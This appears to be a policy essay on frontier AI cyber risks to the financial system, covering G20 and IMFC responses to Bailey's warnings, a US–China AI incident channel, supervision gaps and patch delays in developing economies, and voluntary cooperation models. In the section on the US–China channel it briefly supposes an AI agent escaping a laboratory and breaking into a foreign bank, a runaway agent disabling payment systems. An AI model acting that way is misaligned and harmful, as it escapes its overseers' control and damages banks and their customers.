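Andrew Bailey warned in a letter of 31 August 2026 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (quoted in Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*).

In a letter, Bailey asked firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms", The Record reports. This is close to what the IMF wanted. He also warned that faster patching could cause new problems if firms cannot adapt their testing safely.

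Bailey's request to governments went further than the May post. In a letter quoted in Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026), he said that supporting the safe release and deployment of AI models "on a global basis" should be a priority. Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* reports that many jurisdictions have no protocols for managing the development and release of frontier models.

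The words "on a global basis" matter because most of the G20 has no say in decisions like the US restriction of Mythos to US nationals, which Seers recalled to Reuters. Finance ministers and central bankers also rarely decide on AI releases, so Bailey was asking them to persuade colleagues in other ministries.

### What the ministers did with it

The G20 ministers and governors met in Asheville, North Carolina, on the day of the letter and the day after. Their 17-paragraph *G20 Chair's Statement* (G20, 2026) mentions cyber resilience once, in a clause about using AI to strengthen it. In the same sentence, the ministers and governors recognised the importance of addressing AI's risks, including those to the financial sector. They did not mention AI-enabled attacks on banks or the release of models, but they looked forward to the FSB's sound practices for firms' own use of AI.

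Timing may explain some of the silence, since officials usually negotiate such statements well before a meeting and Bailey's letter appeared on the first day of this one. But the ministers also had other priorities. They wanted to reduce burdensome regulation, and called on standard-setting bodies to support innovation led by the private sector. China objected to four paragraphs, which dealt with wars and energy trade, economic imbalances, and debt, but not to the clause on AI, which was easy to accept because it contained no commitments.

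The G20 used firmer language in March 2017, when its finance ministers and central bank governors warned in Baden-Baden that malicious use of information technology could endanger financial stability. They promised to promote the resilience of financial services and asked the FSB to take stock of existing rules. The threat has grown since then, so the weaker wording of 2026 probably reflects politics more than a change in the evidence.

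Bailey wrote again before the G20's next meeting, in Bangkok on 15 October. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) lists AI, volatile government bond markets and private credit among the letter's main risks. The FSB delivered its final practices on AI and said that safe adoption would remain on its agenda in 2027. This work was useful, but it did not answer the August request about releasing models.

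China's account of the Bangkok meeting mentions AI only as a market risk. Its central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, warned that AI-related asset prices might fall, according to Yicai's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席二十国集团财长和央行行长会议* (2026) ("China's central bank governor Pan Gongsheng attends the G20 finance ministers' and central bank governors' meeting"). Pan also argued that modernising financial regulation should not mean loosening it.

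Two days later the International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC), the ministers and governors who steer the IMF, met in the same city. The US had been pressing other members to call AI "super intelligence" in the committee's statement. The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, ‘advanced intelligence’ risks* (2026) reports that the final version refers instead to "advanced intelligence technologies", whose uncertain impact could amplify financial weaknesses.

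Shalal, Lawder and Strupczewski (2026) report in *IMFC chair says global economy resilient; delegates walk out on Russian official* that delegates walked out of the October meeting over Russia's war against Ukraine. In April the committee had failed to agree on a joint statement for the eighth time, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair’s summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026). The October text was somewhat more successful, since the chair said all members had agreed on the language.

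### A channel for AI incidents between the US and China

In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). It is unclear whether the channel covers finance. An AI agent that escaped from a laboratory and broke into a foreign bank would presumably count as an AI incident, but if criminals used AI to rob the same bank, that might be a matter for the police.

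Such a channel could help most in the first hours of a large outage, when neither government knows whether the other is responsible. If Chinese banks lost their payment systems because of an American company's runaway agent, a quick and credible explanation could prevent retaliation. Instructions for stopping the agent would also help the Chinese central bank. For that, both countries' central banks would need a way to send questions through the channel and get quick answers.

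The US and China tried something similar in 2015, when they agreed not to steal companies' secrets by hacking for commercial gain and set up a hotline for disputes about cybercrime. By 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. A hotline can clear up misunderstandings, but it does little to resolve a dispute like this if the accusation is true.

### What poorer countries are missing

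The most detailed public figures on supervision in emerging market and developing economies come from an IMF survey of 51 countries, published in March 2023 in *Mounting Cyber Threats Mean Financial Firms Urgently Need Better Safeguards*.

| What is missing | Share of central banks or supervisors |
|---|---|
| A specialised cyber risk unit in the supervision department | 68% |
| Required testing of cyber defences, or guidance on it | 64% |
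| A national cyber strategy for the financial sector | 56% |
| A dedicated system for reporting cyber incidents | 54% |
| Dedicated rules on cyber security or technology risk | 42% |

The IMF similarly reported in an April 2024 post that only about half of the countries surveyed had a cyber strategy for the financial sector or dedicated rules. These figures predate Mythos, and some countries have since written the rules they lacked, which is quicker than training inspectors.

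Gaps like these make other IMF proposals harder to carry out. A country that doesn't collect incident reports has little to share, and a supervisor cannot judge a stress test without a cyber unit. The FSB's common reporting format, FIRE, would give such a country a ready-made form but would not provide the staff to act on the reports.

### Small vendors and slow patches

Adrian and colleagues describe two delays in patching software in emerging market and developing economies. Banks may be late to install available patches for software used around the world because they have too few staff or poor routines. Patches for custom-built software, which often runs payment systems and exchanges, may take months to become available because a small vendor has to write them.

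An example with invented numbers shows why the two delays need different help. A small vendor with six developers has supplied payment software to five countries and adapted it for each. When somebody discovers a serious flaw, the developers need 20 days to understand it and write a fix, then ten days per country to adapt and test the fix, one country at a time. Each central bank takes another ten days to install it.

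| | First country | Last country |
|---|---|---|
| Days until the fix is ready | 30 | 70 |
| Days until the central bank has installed it | 40 | 80 |

If the last central bank doubled its installation speed, it would still be exposed for 75 days. If the vendor had enough developers to adapt the fix for all five countries at once, the last central bank would be exposed for only 40 days. Training the central bank's staff would therefore help much less than paying for more developers, although technical assistance normally goes to the central bank.

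The five central banks could share the cost through one joint contract, which could cover an AI-assisted search of the common code, the developers' extra work and a test copy of each payment system. Adrian and colleagues also recommend more secure coding, and closer monitoring of transactions while a flaw remains unfixed. For example, a central bank could hold unusually large payments until someone has confirmed them by phone.

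Custom software does have one advantage, because an attacker who learns to break it can use that knowledge in only a few countries, though AI has weakened this advantage.

### What IMF assistance can deliver

The IMF's technical help on cyber risk usually starts with a request from a central bank or supervisor. IMF staff or outside experts then visit for a week or two. They may compare the country's rules with international guidance, help draft a regulation, train examiners or join them on an inspection. They leave a report with recommendations.

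A central bank like Lesotho's, which runs a payment system that every domestic bank relies on, could ask a mission to review its recovery plan. The experts might find that the backup system uses the same administrator passwords as the main one. They could then show staff how to separate them and help design a yearly test. Even a project this small could shorten the next outage for the whole country.

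The IMF cannot send such missions often. Its January paper on good practices draws on 108 missions, or 27 a year. The IMF classifies about 155 economies as emerging or developing, so if missions were shared equally, each economy would receive one every five or six years. Regional training and written guidance reach more people, but they are less useful for finding the shared password.

Adrian and colleagues want "scalable and proportionate" frameworks for countries with few resources, but they do not describe one. Suppose a small supervisor has four cyber specialists to cover 30 banks and one national payment system. If each specialist works 220 days a year and can spend half of that time on inspections, the team has 440 working days a year for them. If a full inspection takes three people 20 days, it uses 60 of those working days. Inspecting all 31 institutions equally often, the supervisor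 would reach each one about once every four years.

The supervisor could instead inspect the payment system and the four largest banks every year, which would take 300 days. This leaves 140 days for the 26 smaller banks, or a little over five days each. That is enough to check a few things properly:

- Does every administrator need a second proof of identity to log in?
- Has the bank restored its accounts from an offline backup in the past year?
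- How quickly does it patch systems that face the internet?
- Does it know whom to phone during an attack?

The rules for small banks could be almost as short as this list. If a country copied all of DORA, its four specialists would have hundreds of pages to enforce and less time to visit banks. For a foreign bank's subsidiary, the local supervisor could also ask the home supervisor for its findings. The local supervisor would still have to check whether the parent company can keep the local business running, because the home supervisor focuses mainly on the group as a whole.

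### Why governments hold back

Governments are often least willing to give the most useful warnings. An intelligence agency may know that criminals are inside a foreign bank's network because it has hacked the criminals, and a detailed warning would alert them to the agency's hack. An agency may also keep a software flaw secret so that it can use the flaw to spy. Financial supervisors cannot settle these conflicts, because they usually neither hold the secrets nor decide who may see them.

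The agency could leave out how it learned of the intrusion and pass on only what the bank needs, such as the address of the server the intruder is using. This works well between allies. EMDEs outside such alliances may get the warning later or not at all, which is one reason for them to join industry networks as well as sign agreements with other governments.

Trust is even harder to build when the governments involved attack each other's companies. The United States and Britain blamed the NotPetya cyberattack on the Russian military, and Russian authorities belong to the Financial Stability Board. Many member countries, including the United States and China, run offensive cyber operations. A country that gives the other members a full account of its banks' weaknesses might be helping a future attacker.

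Officials can still cooperate on matters that give an attacker little help, such as common definitions, exercises using fictional banks and advice on backups. This restriction limits what the FSB or the G20 can do, however well they cooperate on other subjects.

Differences between national rules are a more ordinary obstacle. Common reporting rules would save international banks time during an attack, as the earlier example of reports to eight authorities shows. The case for making all other rules identical is weaker, because countries can learn from each other's experiments and small supervisors cannot enforce everything that large ones can.

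### Can voluntary cooperation work?

Nearly all of this cooperation is voluntary, but since the Bangladesh theft, Swift, the payment messaging network, has required the banks and other institutions that use it to meet a set of security controls and confirm every year that they do. It has more than 11,000 users in over 200 countries and territories, far more than any group of supervisors reaches. A bank can ask to see another user's confirmation before it accepts payment messages from that user, and Swift can report users that fail to comply to their supervisors.

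This works because banks need the network. A bank in a country with no cyber rules still has to meet Swift's, so its supervisor gets some of the benefit without writing any rules. But the controls cover only the systems connected to Swift, and the poorest banks may struggle to pay for the controls. If these banks fall short, other banks may stop dealing with them, which would protect the network but harm the excluded banks' customers.

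The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, is a tougher model. Its recommendations are not legally binding either, but it assesses countries and publishes a list of those with serious weaknesses. Banks then treat business with those countries as riskier, so governments try hard to get off the list. A similar list for cyber security would pressure finance ministries, but it would also show attackers which countries are vulnerable. Confidential assessments, with money to fix any weaknesses found, would be safer, and the IMF could add them to its existing country reviews.
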